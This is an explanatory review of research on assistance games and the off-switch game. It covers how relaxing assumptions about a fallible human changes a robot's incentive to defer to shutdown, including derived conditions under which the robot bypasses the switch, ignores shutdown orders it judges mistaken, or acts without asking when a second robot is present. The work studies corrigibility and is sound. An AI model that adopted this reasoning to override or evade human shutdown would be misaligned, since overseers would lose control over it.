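# Relaxing the assumptions about humans in assistance games: what follow-up research kept and what it lost

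## The original model, its ideal human and its safety guarantee

An assistance game is a mathematical model of an AI system helping a person whose goals it does not know. The two players are called the human and the robot, though the robot can be any AI system, with or without a body. Both receive the same payoff, which depends on what the human wants. Only she knows what that is, so the robot has to work it out from what she does.

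The model responds to the old problem that people are bad at writing down what they want from machines. If a designer rewards a cleaning robot for picking up dirt, the robot's best strategy may be to dump the dirt out and pick it up again. In an assistance game, nobody has to write the objective down. The robot aims to maximize the human's payoff but starts out uncertain what that payoff is.

The best-known safety result about assistance games is that the robot will let the human switch it off. Researchers first proved it for a human who knows exactly what she wants, sees everything relevant and never presses the wrong button. Nobody is like that, so for about ten years researchers have been checking whether the result still holds for more realistic models of humans.

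### Two players, one payoff

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gave the game its standard definition, and for some years the field called the game by that title, or CIRL for short. Fern and colleagues had published a close relative, the hidden-goal Markov decision process, in 2014, but they treated the human as part of the environment, with no choices of her own to optimize. A CIRL game consists of a set of world states, a set of actions for each player, a rule for how the two actions change the state, and a payoff that depends on the state, both actions and a reward parameter θ. θ contains everything the robot does not know about the human's preferences.

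Before play starts, an initial state and a value of θ are drawn from a prior distribution. Both players know the prior, but only the human sees θ. At each step, both players observe the state, act, see each other's action and receive the same payoff. A solution is a pair of policies, one per player, and the optimal pair has the highest expected sum of discounted payoffs, averaged over the prior.

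This definition has barely changed since. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fisac, 2026) uses the same components, with the human moving first at each step. But the number of possible goals has grown from around ten or fewer in early studies to about 10⁴⁰⁰ in *AssistanceZero* (2025).

Assistance games build on an older technique, inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a person's reward function, or what they want, from their behaviour. It is the inverse of ordinary reinforcement learning, which finds good behaviour for a given reward function. To make this inference, the robot needs a human model, an assumption about how goals produce actions. The simplest model assumes that the human acts optimally. A common, less strict version is the Boltzmann-rational human, who picks each action with probability proportional to exp(β × the action's value). At β = 0 she chooses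 at random, and as β grows she gets closer to always choosing the best action.

Inverse reinforcement learning on its own falls short of assistance in two ways. The first is easy to fix. A robot that watches someone get her morning coffee and adopts her goal will try to get coffee for itself, when it should be making hers. The second problem is more fundamental. The technique treats the human as though nobody were watching her, but if she knows that a robot is learning from her, and that what it learns will affect her payoff later, she has a reason to act differently.

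The shared payoff gives the human a reason to teach the robot θ and the robot a reason to learn it, without designers having to program in either motive. The human gains when the robot understands θ because the robot's later actions count towards her payoff, so teaching can be worthwhile even if it lowers her immediate payoff. The robot gains from knowing θ because its payoff also depends on θ.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues worked through a small example in which a human and a robot make paperclips and staples. Each paperclip is worth θ to the human and each staple 1 − θ, where θ is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1. The human goes first and makes two items in any mix. The robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ = 0.49, so that she slightly prefers staples. Acting alone, she would make two staples, for a payoff of 1.02. The robot would conclude that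 she prefers staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9 to her, for a total of 46.92. If she instead makes one of each, she gives up 0.02 on her own items but gains 4.1 from the robot's, because a robot that infers she is roughly indifferent makes 50 of each, worth 50 to her, for a total of 51.

In the optimal solution she makes one of each whenever θ lies between 41/92 and 51/92 (about 0.45 to 0.55). A human acting purely for the goal would do so only at exactly 0.5. Researchers call the goal-pursuing kind a literal human and the teaching kind a pedagogic human. The same authors also ran grid-navigation simulations with 500 randomly drawn reward functions and an algorithm in the human's role. Demonstrations chosen for their teaching value left the robot with better estimates of the reward and better later performance than expert demonstrations did.

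The optimal pair of policies is the best that two players can do if they agree on their policies before the human learns θ, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged that nobody can program a real person to follow such a plan. Finding the plan is also hard. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) studied a repeated version in which θ can change every round. They proved that, if a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is true, no efficient algorithm can guarantee more than a fraction 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of the best pair's payoff in the long run. This limit holds even when a single planner controls both players. They separately address the further problem of getting two independent players to converge on matching policies.

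### The off-switch game

A machine with almost any fixed goal has some reason to avoid being shut down. A robot whose goal is to fetch coffee, for example, can't do so once it is off. In 2015, Soares and colleagues tried to fix this by adding terms to a robot's utility function, but at best this made the robot indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues asked whether making the robot uncertain about the human's goals would work better.

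The off-switch game is a very small assistance game. The robot has one candidate action, a, whose value to the human is U. The human knows U, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it. Being switched off has a value of zero. The robot moves first and can take the action immediately without consulting the human, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the human can switch it off or let it go ahead.

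| Robot's move | Human presses the switch | Human lets it go ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Propose a and wait | 0 | U |
| Act at once | U | U |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

The game lets the robot choose whether the human can switch it off, which may look odd. Hadfield-Menell explained in an interview on the podcast AXRP that the game is meant to measure the robot's incentive to accept oversight, so it has to include an option with no oversight.

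The deference incentive, Δ, is the expected value of letting the human decide minus the value of the robot's best alternative, which is the larger of zero and the expected value of U. The robot strictly prefers to wait for her decision if Δ is positive, and prefers to act without waiting for her decision or to switch itself off if Δ is negative.

Suppose the human is rational, meaning that she lets the action go ahead exactly when U is at least zero. Then Δ cannot be negative, which can be proved in a few steps.

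1. If U is positive she approves, and the payoff is U. If U is negative she presses the switch, and the payoff is 0. So deferring always yields the larger of U and 0.
2. Acting at once yields U, which is never more than that. Switching off yields 0, which is never more than that either.
3. Deferring is therefore at least as good as each alternative for every possible U, and so it is at least as good on average, whatever the robot believes about U. Hence Δ ≥ 0.
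4. Deferring beats acting at once by the expected size of the harm that her veto prevents. That is above zero if the robot gives any probability to U being negative. It beats switching off by the expected size of the benefit she lets through, which is above zero if the robot gives any probability to U being positive. Δ is the smaller of these two amounts, so if the robot is unsure of the sign of U, then Δ > 0.

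This is Theorem 1 of the off-switch paper. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) works through an example from Stuart Russell, a co-author of the off-switch paper, in which a robot assistant is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. The robot thinks the hotel's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60, so booking without asking has an expected value of 10. If the robot asks, Alice approves with probability 0.6, in which case the hotel is worth 30 on average, so asking has an expected value of 18 and Δ is 8. If the range instead runs from −10 to 90, the robot is 90% sure she wants the hotel. Booking is then worth 40 and asking 40.5, so the robot still asks, but Δ falls to 0.5.

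The theorem guarantees the sign of Δ but sets no minimum for its size, and a confident robot can have a Δ so small that a minor disturbance makes it negative. When the robot's belief about U is a bell curve, Δ grows with the curve's spread and shrinks as its mean moves away from zero. A robot that is certain of U gains nothing by asking, so Δ is zero with a rational human, and any chance that she answers wrongly makes it negative.

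Waiting is worthwhile because the human presses the switch in just those cases where the action is bad. Uncertainty alone would not produce this result. If the switch went off at random, the expected value of waiting would be a weighted average of the value of acting and the value of being off, which cannot exceed the higher of the two.

### Deference as a way of buying information

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared their theorem to a standard result in decision theory about the value of information. In the version I. J. Good proved in 1967, an agent that maximizes expected utility and updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule can never expect to do worse by looking at free evidence before it chooses. The human's answer is evidence of this kind, since the robot learns the sign of U from it.

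The comparison is close, but Neth points out that a robot that defers to the human gives up the choice, which it would keep if it only learned her answer. This makes no difference with a rational human, because a robot that learned the sign of U would make the same choice as her anyway. But if her answer might be misleading, the robot can value hearing it and still prefer not to be bound by it, so deference may fail even though Good's theorem still holds.

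Neth also observes that the theorem requires a robot that maximizes expected utility and is certain that it will update correctly. Robots that give extra weight to worst cases can rationally refuse free information. Most of the follow-up work, however, has kept the ideal robot and changed the assumptions about the human.

### What the ideal human is like

Six idealizations about her matter for what came later. Some belong to the off-switch game, some to the wider assistance game.

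1. She chooses correctly. At the switch she approves good actions and vetoes bad ones, every time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues loosened this in the second half of the same paper, with a human who makes random mistakes.
2. She knows her own complete preferences. She observes θ at the start, it stays fixed, and it ranks any two outcomes against each other. Hadfield-Menell told AXRP that her complete knowledge of the objective "seems perhaps fishy". As *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) notes, earlier versions of the game also assume a single utility, which leaves no room for someone who cannot say which of two outcomes she prefers.
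3. She sees the whole situation. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, put the assumption sharply: the human knows everything that the AI does. The original authors did consider a robot missing some fact that the human has. The opposite gap, where the robot knows more, is the more worrying one with a very capable system.
4. She plays her part in an optimal teaching strategy. The off-switch game hardly uses this, since she moves last and has no later robot decision to influence. In longer games the best achievable payoff depends on it.
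5. She is the only principal, that is, the only person on whose behalf the robot acts. Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, point out that several humans with different payoffs may have reasons to mislead the robot about what they want. A lone human who shares its payoff has none.
6. The robot models her correctly. Its prior covers her true goals, and its human model matches how she behaves. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, constructed cases in which errors in the robot's reward model remove its incentive to obey a shutdown command.

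The first and last assumptions are easy to confuse. If a human makes mistakes but the robot knows how often she makes them, only the first assumption has failed. The last can fail even when she is perfectly rational, if the robot is wrong about what she could possibly want. This failure tends to be worse because more data may not fix it. Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, remarked to Hadfield-Menell that Bayesian inference can recover from a prior that is off by a factor of two, but not from one that rules out the truth.

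The theorem also assumes that the game lasts one round and that asking the human carries no penalty, and both assumptions are fragile. *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* (Freedman and Gleave, 2022) considers a game of 100 rounds with two possible actions, one worth −1 to the human and the other worth 1. When the robot proposes the bad action, the human tells it to shut down. If the robot can ignore her, it sits out the round and proposes the other action in the next, because 99 rounds of possible benefit remain. Giving her a third answer, "wait", could restore deference, because an instruction to shut down would then mean that nothing else is worth trying. As for the second assumption, in the second hotel example the robot books without asking if the penalty for asking is above 0.5.

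### What counts as the guarantee surviving

The central property is deference to the off switch, which holds when Δ stays at or above zero. The off-switch theorem covers only this property, which is narrower than corrigibility, the term people use for a system's willingness to be corrected or shut down. The 2015 definition by Soares and colleagues, which *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) quotes at length, also requires that the system not manipulate or deceive its programmers, that it tend to repair broken safety measures or at least report them, and that any new agents it builds be corrigible too.

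A second property is value, the payoff the human actually gets. With the ideal human, the two properties coincide. Deferring always earns the larger of U and zero, and a robot that could read her mind would earn no more. With other humans, the properties can diverge in either direction. Carey and Everitt describe a chatbot that manipulates its user and then does the opposite of what she instructs, yet shuts down whenever it should, so she benefits without having control. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed that a designer can raise Δ by making the robot more uncertain than the evidence warrants, but that past a certain point this lowers the human's payoff. The loss is steeper when the robot has more actions to choose from.

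The third property, which came later, is whether the robot has any incentive to hide information from the human. In the original off-switch game she already knows U, so the robot has nothing to hide. But Garber and colleagues cite 2024 work by Emmons and colleagues in which she sees only part of the situation, and a robot that shares her payoff can still have reason to tamper with what she observes.

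For each altered human, each property gets one of four verdicts. It is kept if it still holds without extra conditions. It is kept under a new condition if it holds only when something extra is true, such as a limit on how often the human errs. It is lost if an optimal robot violates it in even one game of the new kind, because the original was a guarantee, though the robot may still behave well in most games. It is not tested if the researchers relaxed the assumption but measured something else, such as payoff in a game that has no off switch.

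## A human who makes random mistakes at the off switch

To show why a robot should not defer to just anyone, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool with no adult on board. It would be irresponsible for the car to offer the toddler an off switch, because the car has a very good idea of what it is supposed to do and the toddler could hardly recognize a driving fault, let alone respond sensibly. The argument rests on the toddler's poor judgement, so it would not apply to an adult with a physical disability.

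So a robot that serves people well will sometimes refuse to let them stop it. It is therefore useful to know how good a person's judgement must be before the robot should defer to her. The models used to work this out change only how reliably she uses the off switch. She still knows what the action is worth to her, the game still lasts one round, and the robot knows how often she errs.

### A noisy human and a bell-curve belief

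Hadfield-Menell and colleagues replaced the ideal human with a Boltzmann-rational one. The probability that she lets an action of value U run is

π(U) = 1 / (1 + exp(−βU)).

With β = 0.1, she approves an action worth 50 more than 99% of the time, an action worth 10 about 73% of the time, and an action worth 1 only slightly more often than a coin flip would. Her mistakes cluster where little is at stake. That is a generous assumption, since real people also make mistakes about large and unfamiliar matters. (The original paper puts 1/β where β stands here, so in its formulas zero means perfect rationality.)

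The robot's belief about U is a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) with mean μ and variance σ², so the deference incentive Δ takes a simple form.

1. If the robot defers, the human gets U when she lets the action run and zero otherwise, so deferring is worth E[πU]. The robot's best alternative is worth the larger of μ and zero.
2. For a Gaussian, a standard identity known as Stein's lemma gives E[πU] = μE[π] + σ²E[π′]. Here π′ is the slope of π, or how fast her chance of approving rises as the action gets better.
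3. If μ is positive or zero, the best alternative is to act, which is worth μ. Subtracting it leaves Δ = σ²E[π′] − μ(1 − E[π]), and 1 − E[π] is the probability that she stops an action the robot would have taken.
4. If μ is negative, the best alternative is to switch off. Then Δ = σ²E[π′] − |μ|E[π], and E[π] is the probability that she lets through an action the robot would have dropped.
5. In both cases she has overruled the robot's best guess. Calling that event a correction, C, gives one formula:

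Δ = σ²E[π′] − |μ|Pr(C).

The term |μ|Pr(C) is the expected loss from corrections if they were unrelated to U, as when lightning strikes the switch. The robot's best guess is worth |μ| more than the alternative, and a correction overturns it with probability Pr(C). The term σ²E[π′] is the expected gain from her corrections depending on U. It is large when the robot is very uncertain about U and her approval responds strongly to how good the action is. If her approval did not rise with U on average, no amount of uncertainty could make Δ positive.

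For a Boltzmann human, the slope π′ equals βπ(1 − π), so lowering β weakens the case for asking her. Predictability weakens it too, because the robot learns little from her answer if it can already tell that she will almost certainly press the switch.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues plotted the boundary between deferring and not deferring for three values of μ, but gave no closed formula for it. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, supplied one. The robot defers if and only if

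|μ| ≤ βσ²/2.

The result is simple because it reduces to a comparison of odds. Suppose μ is positive and U is either x or −x, for some stake x > 0. Under the bell curve, x is exp(2μx/σ²) times as likely as −x, and those are the odds that the robot's own guess is right. At the same stake, a Boltzmann human is exp(βx) times as likely to choose correctly as wrongly. Deferring is better if her odds are higher than the robot's, which means β > 2μ/σ². This condition doesn't depend on x, so the same one of them is the better judge at every stake.

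If a robot expects an action to be worth μ = 10, with a standard deviation σ of 20, and the human has β = 0.1, the limit βσ²/2 is 20. This is more than μ, so the robot defers. If σ falls to 10, the limit drops to 5 and the robot acts without her. When μ is exactly zero, the robot favors neither acting nor switching off, so it defers to anyone who does better than chance. With the toddler in the car, σ and β are both small, so the limit is low and the robot defers only if μ is close to zero.

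A robot that is certain of U has σ = 0, so the limit is zero as well. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues state as a corollary that such a robot won't defer to a human who has any chance of making a mistake, even one who is right 99.9% of the time. They use this to argue against giving a machine a fixed objective that it treats as certain, because the machine would then have a reason to disable its off switch whenever someone might press it by mistake.

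The same formula implies that a robot that starts out uncertain will eventually stop deferring as it learns what a person wants and σ shrinks, unless its best guess settles at exactly zero or her β changes enough to compensate. In the model, she is better off when it stops, because the robot's beliefs are assumed to be accurate. This is no longer guaranteed when she gives repeated orders or the robot's model of her is mistaken.

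### Any belief and any pattern of mistakes

Bell curves and Boltzmann choices keep the algebra manageable, but they don't fit every case. A robot might think an action is probably useful but has a small chance of being a disaster, and that belief isn't shaped like a bell curve. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) allows any belief about U and any error rate.

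They also wanted both players to be rational in the game theorist's sense, so they moved the human's mistakes into her utility function. A person who chooses correctly with probability p becomes a rational player who maximizes her true utility with probability p and its negative otherwise. Chance determines whether the action is good or bad and which kind of human the robot faces, which makes four small games. The players want the same thing in two of these games and are directly opposed in the other two. The robot does not know which game it is in, so it averages over all four.

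*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* criticizes the model as psychologically strange because it represents a fallible person as someone out to minimize her own utility. The model can still reproduce any error rate when she has only two options, because the wrong choice is also the worst one. With three or more options, it would exaggerate her mistakes, because a person who misses the best option rarely chooses the worst.

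According to Wängberg and colleagues, the robot's decision depends on five numbers:

- p, the probability that the action is good (U at or above zero)
- g, the average value of the action if it is good
- h, the average harm it does if it is bad
- r⁺, the probability that the human approves a good action
- r⁻, the probability that she vetoes a bad one

Acting alone and deferring lead to different results only when she would press the switch. Sometimes she stops a good action, which happens with probability p(1 − r⁺) and costs g on average. Sometimes she stops a bad one, which happens with probability (1 − p)r⁻ and saves h. Bypassing her is therefore better than deferring exactly when

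p(1 − r⁺)g > (1 − p)r⁻h.

The robot bypasses her when the expected good that she would wrongly veto exceeds the expected harm that she would rightly veto. Wängberg and colleagues' corollary for this comparison appears to contain slips. As printed, it allows a bypass only if the sum of two terms is positive, but neither term can be above zero, so no robot would ever bypass anyone. Deriving the condition from the payoffs, as above, avoids this problem.

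Deferring also has to beat switching off, which requires the expected benefit from good actions she approves to exceed the expected harm from bad actions she approves: pr⁺g > (1 − p)(1 − r⁻)h.

Five numbers are enough only if her error rate does not depend on how good or how bad the action is. Suppose a bad action does harm of either 1 or 100, with equal probability, and she catches every large harm and misses every small one. Her veto rate r⁻ is 0.5 and the average harm h is 50.5. Multiplying them gives about 25 units of harm prevented per bad action, but she actually prevents 50. A Boltzmann human also errs less often when the stakes are larger, so the calculation for her has to treat each stake separately. The five numbers still give the exact answer when there is only one possible good value and one possible bad value.

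### How reliable she has to be

Suppose an action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.8 and −20 otherwise. Acting at once has an expected value of 8 − 4 = 4. If the human decides correctly with probability r, whether the action is good or bad, deferring has an expected value of 8r − 4(1 − r), or 12r − 4. Deferring is therefore better than acting at once only if r is more than 2/3.

If the robot becomes more confident and puts the probability of +10 at 0.95, acting is worth 8.5 and deferring is worth 10.5r − 1, so deferring is better only if she is right more than about 90.5% of the time. Someone who gets nine decisions in ten right was comfortably accurate enough before, but the robot's greater confidence now puts her just below the threshold.

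In general, the accuracy she needs is max(G, H) / (G + H), where G is the action's expected good (here 0.8 × 10 = 8) and H is its expected harm (here 0.2 × 20 = 4). This is never below one half, and it approaches 1 as the robot becomes sure that the action is good or sure that it is harmful.

A Boltzmann human with β = 0.1 approves the +10 action with probability 0.731 and wrongly approves the −20 action with probability 0.119. The table shows what the robot does at three levels of confidence.

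| Probability that the action is good | Value of acting alone | Accuracy needed if errors ignore the stakes | Value of deferring to a Boltzmann human, β = 0.1 | Robot's choice with the Boltzmann human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 4.0 | 0.667 | 5.37 | Defer |
| 0.95 | 8.5 | 0.905 | 6.83 | Bypass |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 0.980 | 7.21 | Bypass |

At a probability of 0.95, her β would have to rise to about 0.22 before the robot deferred. At 0.8, her β could fall to about 0.05 before the robot stopped deferring.

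The 0.95 gamble also shows why it was worth dropping the Gaussian assumption. A Gaussian with the same mean and variance puts the required β at about 0.40, nearly twice the true figure, so a robot using it would bypass a human with β = 0.3 when it should defer to her. The Gaussian spreads the risk into a thin tail, which gives an expected harm of about 0.3 instead of the actual 1. A veto is most valuable against rare disasters, and the Gaussian misses most of that value in this gamble.

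*On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop, 2025) simplifies the game to two yes-or-no uncertainties: whether the action is better than shutdown and whether the human is rational. If the possible gain and harm are also the same size, the accuracy rule becomes the near-truism that the robot defers when the human is more likely than the robot to be right.

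### Making the robot doubt itself on purpose

If uncertainty makes a robot defer, a designer might want to add some. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied this with a model in which a designer programs a robot for a customer she has never met. She knows how tastes vary across the customer base, and the robot will receive a noisy hint about what its own customer wants. The designer can program the robot to treat the hint as less reliable than it is, which keeps its uncertainty, σ, and therefore its incentive to defer, Δ, high.

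The customer's average payoff is highest when the robot is as uncertain as the evidence warrants. As its uncertainty rises past that point, the robot discounts evidence about her tastes and gets worse at choosing what to propose. Her payoff falls faster when the robot has more actions to choose from, because choosing well then matters more.

In the worked example, suppose the true probability is 0.95 and the designer sets the robot's belief to 0.8. The robot then defers to the Boltzmann human, who gets 6.83 on average instead of the 8.5 she could have had. Having a working off switch leaves her 1.67 worse off on average.

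That could protect her against an overconfident robot. If the robot believes 0.95 and the truth is 0.8, it acts alone and she gets 4, when deferring would have given her 5.37. On these figures, the protection is worthwhile if the designer thinks the chance of such overconfidence is above about 55%. But the designer can instead build that suspicion into the robot's beliefs at its actual strength, and the robot will then defer exactly when deferring is better for her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues similarly advise designers to represent uncertainty accurately, because an overconfident robot is hard to correct and an underconfident one is ineffective.

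In *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025), the AI agent learns to defer without needing to be uncertain about the human's goals. At each step it chooses between acting on its own and asking, and it learns from rewards to ask when risks are high and to act alone when it is safe. The original off-switch game is a special case of this model, but one in which the human always responds, and does so deterministically, so the comparison does not show how well the approach works with a human who errs at random.

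### A robot that learns her tastes first

In all of these models, the robot starts with a belief about U and can learn more only from the human's decision at the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues noted this as an important limitation. A robot with another source of information might disable its switch, learn more about U from that source, and then decide for itself.

In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon put a learning stage before the decision. In a signalling game, a player with private information sends a message to a player without it. Here the message is a list of the human's choices between pairs of options, and the robot uses it to estimate her utility. In their running example, the human reports several times which of two amounts of butter she prefers in a risotto. The robot then fits a curve to her taste using a Gaussian process,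 a statistical method that estimates a function and the uncertainty of the estimate at each point.

The robot then considers a new recipe. It can use the new recipe, stay with her usual one, or propose the change and let her decide. Her usual recipe replaces the off state, so the fallback no longer has to be worth zero.

Benavoli and colleagues tried two ways of modelling an imperfect human with a single utility. In one, random noise disturbs her judgment of how good each option is. She chooses almost at random between options of similar value but gets the obvious choices right, much as a Boltzmann human does. The noise affects both the choices in her message and her decision at the switch. With this human, they recovered the main results of the original paper.

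| | Human never errs | Human errs at random |
|---|---|---|
| **Robot is certain of her utility** | Deferring ties with the best alternative | Deferring is never optimal |
| **Robot is uncertain** | Deferring is always optimal | Deferring is optimal if what she knows outweighs her errors |

The agreement is reassuring because the robot's uncertainty now comes from an actual learning procedure. It is also expected, since after the message arrives, the robot has a Gaussian belief about two options and faces a noisy human, which is nearly the game that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had already solved.

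The other imperfect human has a limit of discernibility. She makes no random errors, but if two options differ by less than a fixed amount she cannot tell them apart and selects both. The robot's payoff from deferring is then a pair of values, less a small penalty for her indecision, and it needs a rule for comparing a pair with a single number. A cautious rule requires even the lower value to match the robot's best alternative. A lenient rule requires it only of the higher value. (People who cannot rank options because they care about several things at once raise the separate problem of incomplete preferences.)

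Benavoli and colleagues conclude that with this human too, the robot must be uncertain if it is to leave its switch alone, but their formal result supports this only for choices she might get wrong. A robot that is certain does worse by deferring only when the two options are too close for her to distinguish. When the gap is wider, she makes no mistakes, so the robot loses nothing by deferring and is indifferent, as it would be with an ideal human.

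#### When asking has a price

Benavoli and colleagues then added a penalty for each message. The robot has already received her list of choices, so the penalty for that message doesn't affect what it does next, but deferring requires one more exchange. A robot that is certain of her utility now never defers, even to a human who never errs, because the tie in the top left of the table becomes a small loss. An uncertain robot defers only if the expected benefit of her decision is at least as large as the penalty for asking.

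As in the hotel example, a sufficiently confident robot will bypass even a perfect human if asking carries any fixed penalty. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that people who value the off switch should not penalize the robot for contacting them. This advice is harder to follow in an office than in a model, because each request for approval takes somebody's time.

#### Robots that keep only a best guess

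Benavoli and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations to test how much the robot's method of estimation matters. In each, they drew a random utility function, generated 30 noisy preferences from it, and had the robot choose using four estimation methods. Three of the methods kept some measure of uncertainty and led to broadly similar decisions. The fourth, which the researchers treat as equivalent to an ordinary neural network, kept only the most probable utility function, and the robot that used it never deferred.

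The simulation adds little evidence of its own, since a robot with only a best guess behaves as though it were certain, and the corollary from the original paper already covers that case. But it does show how easily the case could arise in practice. Designers could make a robot overconfident without meaning to, just by picking an estimation method that discards the uncertainty. Rough estimates of uncertainty did nearly as well as the most exact and computationally demanding method.

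It is less certain that the human will be honest. Benavoli and colleagues argue that she has no reason to send a misleading message, since the robot is trying to maximize her payoff. But they note that in a single round with random noise, a distorted message might lead to a better outcome for her if she is about to misjudge the new recipe at the switch. They expect this exception to disappear over repeated play, but they leave the proof for later and assume honest messages.

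### Two robots and one fallible human

A robot that would defer when alone may stop deferring when another robot is involved. Agrawal and colleagues show this with two robots that each control an advertising campaign under the same marketing manager, who is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1. Each robot expects its own campaign to be worth 0.48 and the other's −0.48, with a standard deviation of 1 for each. The limit on |μ| for deferring is 0.5, so either robot alone would wait for the manager's approval. If both campaigns run, they share a budget, and the joint payoff is 40% of one campaign's value plus 60% of the other's.

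Suppose one robot has already launched its campaign. If the other waits, the manager chooses between running both campaigns and running only the first. The second robot thinks the first campaign would lose money on its own and knows the manager might choose that option by mistake, so it launches too. The only stable outcome in which neither robot randomizes is that both launch without asking. By their own estimates, this is worth −0.10 to one robot and 0.10 to the other. If both had waited, they would have expected 0.39 and 0.40.

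This failure occurs only if the manager makes errors. If she always picked the best outcome open to her, each robot would do at least as well by waiting as by launching, whatever the other one did. The failure also depends on how the payoffs combine. Agrawal and colleagues prove that if the value of running both actions is the sum of their separate values, robots that defer individually also defer together. They call this exception knife-edge. Adding a constant bonus of 0.15 for running both is enough to make a robot with a mean of 0.4 act instead of wait when the other robot acts, because its effective mean becomes 0.55.

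### Verdict

A robot still defers to a human who makes random mistakes at the off switch, but only if she is a good enough judge relative to the robot's confidence. For a Boltzmann human and a Gaussian belief, this new condition is |μ| ≤ βσ²/2. A message cost or a second robot can stop the robot from deferring even when the condition holds.

The original value result, that deferring always earns the larger of U and zero, is **lost**. In the example with a probability of 0.8, deferring to an ideal human would earn 8 on average, while deferring to the Boltzmann human earns 5.37. An accurate robot playing alone still chooses whichever of its three moves is best for the human on average, which sometimes means ignoring her.

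These games do not test the robot's incentive to hide information, because the human still knows exactly what the action is worth to her.

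## A robot that learns from a fallible human's orders

The human in the off-switch game answers only once, but someone who lives with a household robot gives it orders for years, and some of them are mistakes. As the robot learns what she usually wants, it gets better at spotting these mistakes and so has more reason to overrule her. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) works out how far the robot will go in overruling her and when this is good for her.

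### Orders the robot may disobey

In each round of Milli and colleagues' model, the human orders an action and the robot chooses which action to carry out. Every action has measurable features, such as the length of a route or the price of a meal. Only the human knows the reward parameter θ, which contains the weight she gives to each feature, and an action's reward is the weighted sum of its features. They mostly studied a version in which one round's action has no effect on the next round. The human is again Boltzmann-rational.

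Unlike a robot that defers in the off-switch game, this one hears the order and can still decide whether to follow it. Milli and colleagues therefore measured its obedience, the probability that it follows an order, instead of the deference incentive Δ. They also measured how much more reward it earns than a robot that always obeys.

Suppose a person prefers either coffee or tea and orders the drink she prefers 80% of the time. The robot starts out thinking each preference is equally likely. Each order multiplies the odds on the drink she names by 4. After the first order, the robot is 80% sure of her taste and brings what she asked for. If she orders coffee on the first two mornings, the odds on coffee reach 16 to 1. An order for tea on the third morning only cuts them to 4 to 1, so the robot still brings coffee. After many mornings, it nearly always brings the drink she prefers, which means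 overriding about 20% of her orders.

Milli and colleagues proved that this pattern holds generally:

1. The optimal robot picks the action with the highest expected reward, given everything her orders have taught it. In every round it expects to do at least as well as a robot that always obeys, because obeying is one of its options.
2. The optimal robot always obeys if and only if the human is rational. If she never errs, the robot can rule out every θ that would make any of her orders a mistake. Her latest order is then the best action under every θ that remains. If she does err, and the robot's prior includes her true θ, the robot eventually learns enough to recognize some of her errors.
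3. Any robot whose estimate of θ converges to the truth ends up obeying only the orders that are optimal. Its obedience falls to the rate at which she gives optimal orders, and its reward rises to what perfect orders would have earned.

A less reliable human gains more from the robot's disobedience in the long run, because she makes more errors for it to correct. But her orders are also noisier evidence about θ, so the robot takes longer to learn from them.

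The model has no dedicated off switch, but shutting down can be one of the actions the human orders. A robot that has learned θ will ignore a shutdown order that it recognizes as a slip. She would want this on reflection if the robot's model of her is accurate, but it also means she can no longer count on being able to stop the robot.

### How a wrong model changes obedience

In the simulations, the human chose among 10 actions with 10 features each, and both her weights and the feature values came from a normal distribution. Her β was 0.5 (2 in the paper, which uses the inverse convention). By a rough calculation, a human with this β orders the best of the ten actions only about half the time, so a robot that learns θ perfectly disobeys about half of her orders.

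The simulated robot used maximum-likelihood estimation, which picks the θ that makes the human's past orders most probable, without using a prior over θ. It earned more reward than a blindly obedient robot and approached the maximum possible, while its obedience fell as predicted.

Maximum-likelihood estimation only approximates the optimal policy, but it has two advantages. First, it makes the robot obedient early on. If the size of the estimated weights is capped, the robot follows the human's first order whenever some θ would make that order the best choice. No other robot that acts on an estimate of θ is more obedient to the first order. An optimal robot with a strong prior might instead dismiss that order as a mistake.

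The other advantage is that a wrong β does not change the robot's actions. If the robot thinks she is noisier than she is, it infers stronger preferences from the same orders. All the estimated weights grow by the same factor, so the ranking of actions stays the same. For the optimal robot, however, β determines how much weight her orders get relative to the prior, so a wrong value can change what it does. Milli and colleagues caution that real people are not Boltzmann-rational, and the result covers only errors in β.

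Missing features do more harm. If the robot doesn't represent something she cares about, it becomes less obedient than it should be and can earn less reward than a robot that always obeys. Suppose a robot ranks hotels only by price. In its model, the best hotel must be either the cheapest or the most expensive. If she orders a mid-priced one because it is near her sister, no value of θ in that model can explain the order, so the robot books something else. Irrelevant extra features make the robot more obedient, and it still learns the right weights in the end. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend erring towards a more complex model.

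The robot can also test whether its model is missing features. It obeys the first ten orders unconditionally and checks whether it would have followed each one if that order had been the first. A robot with a good model should nearly always find that it would have. If it finds too many orders it would have refused, it concludes that its model is wrong and obeys from then on. In the simulations, this robot did better than one without the test when features were missing, and just as well when none were.

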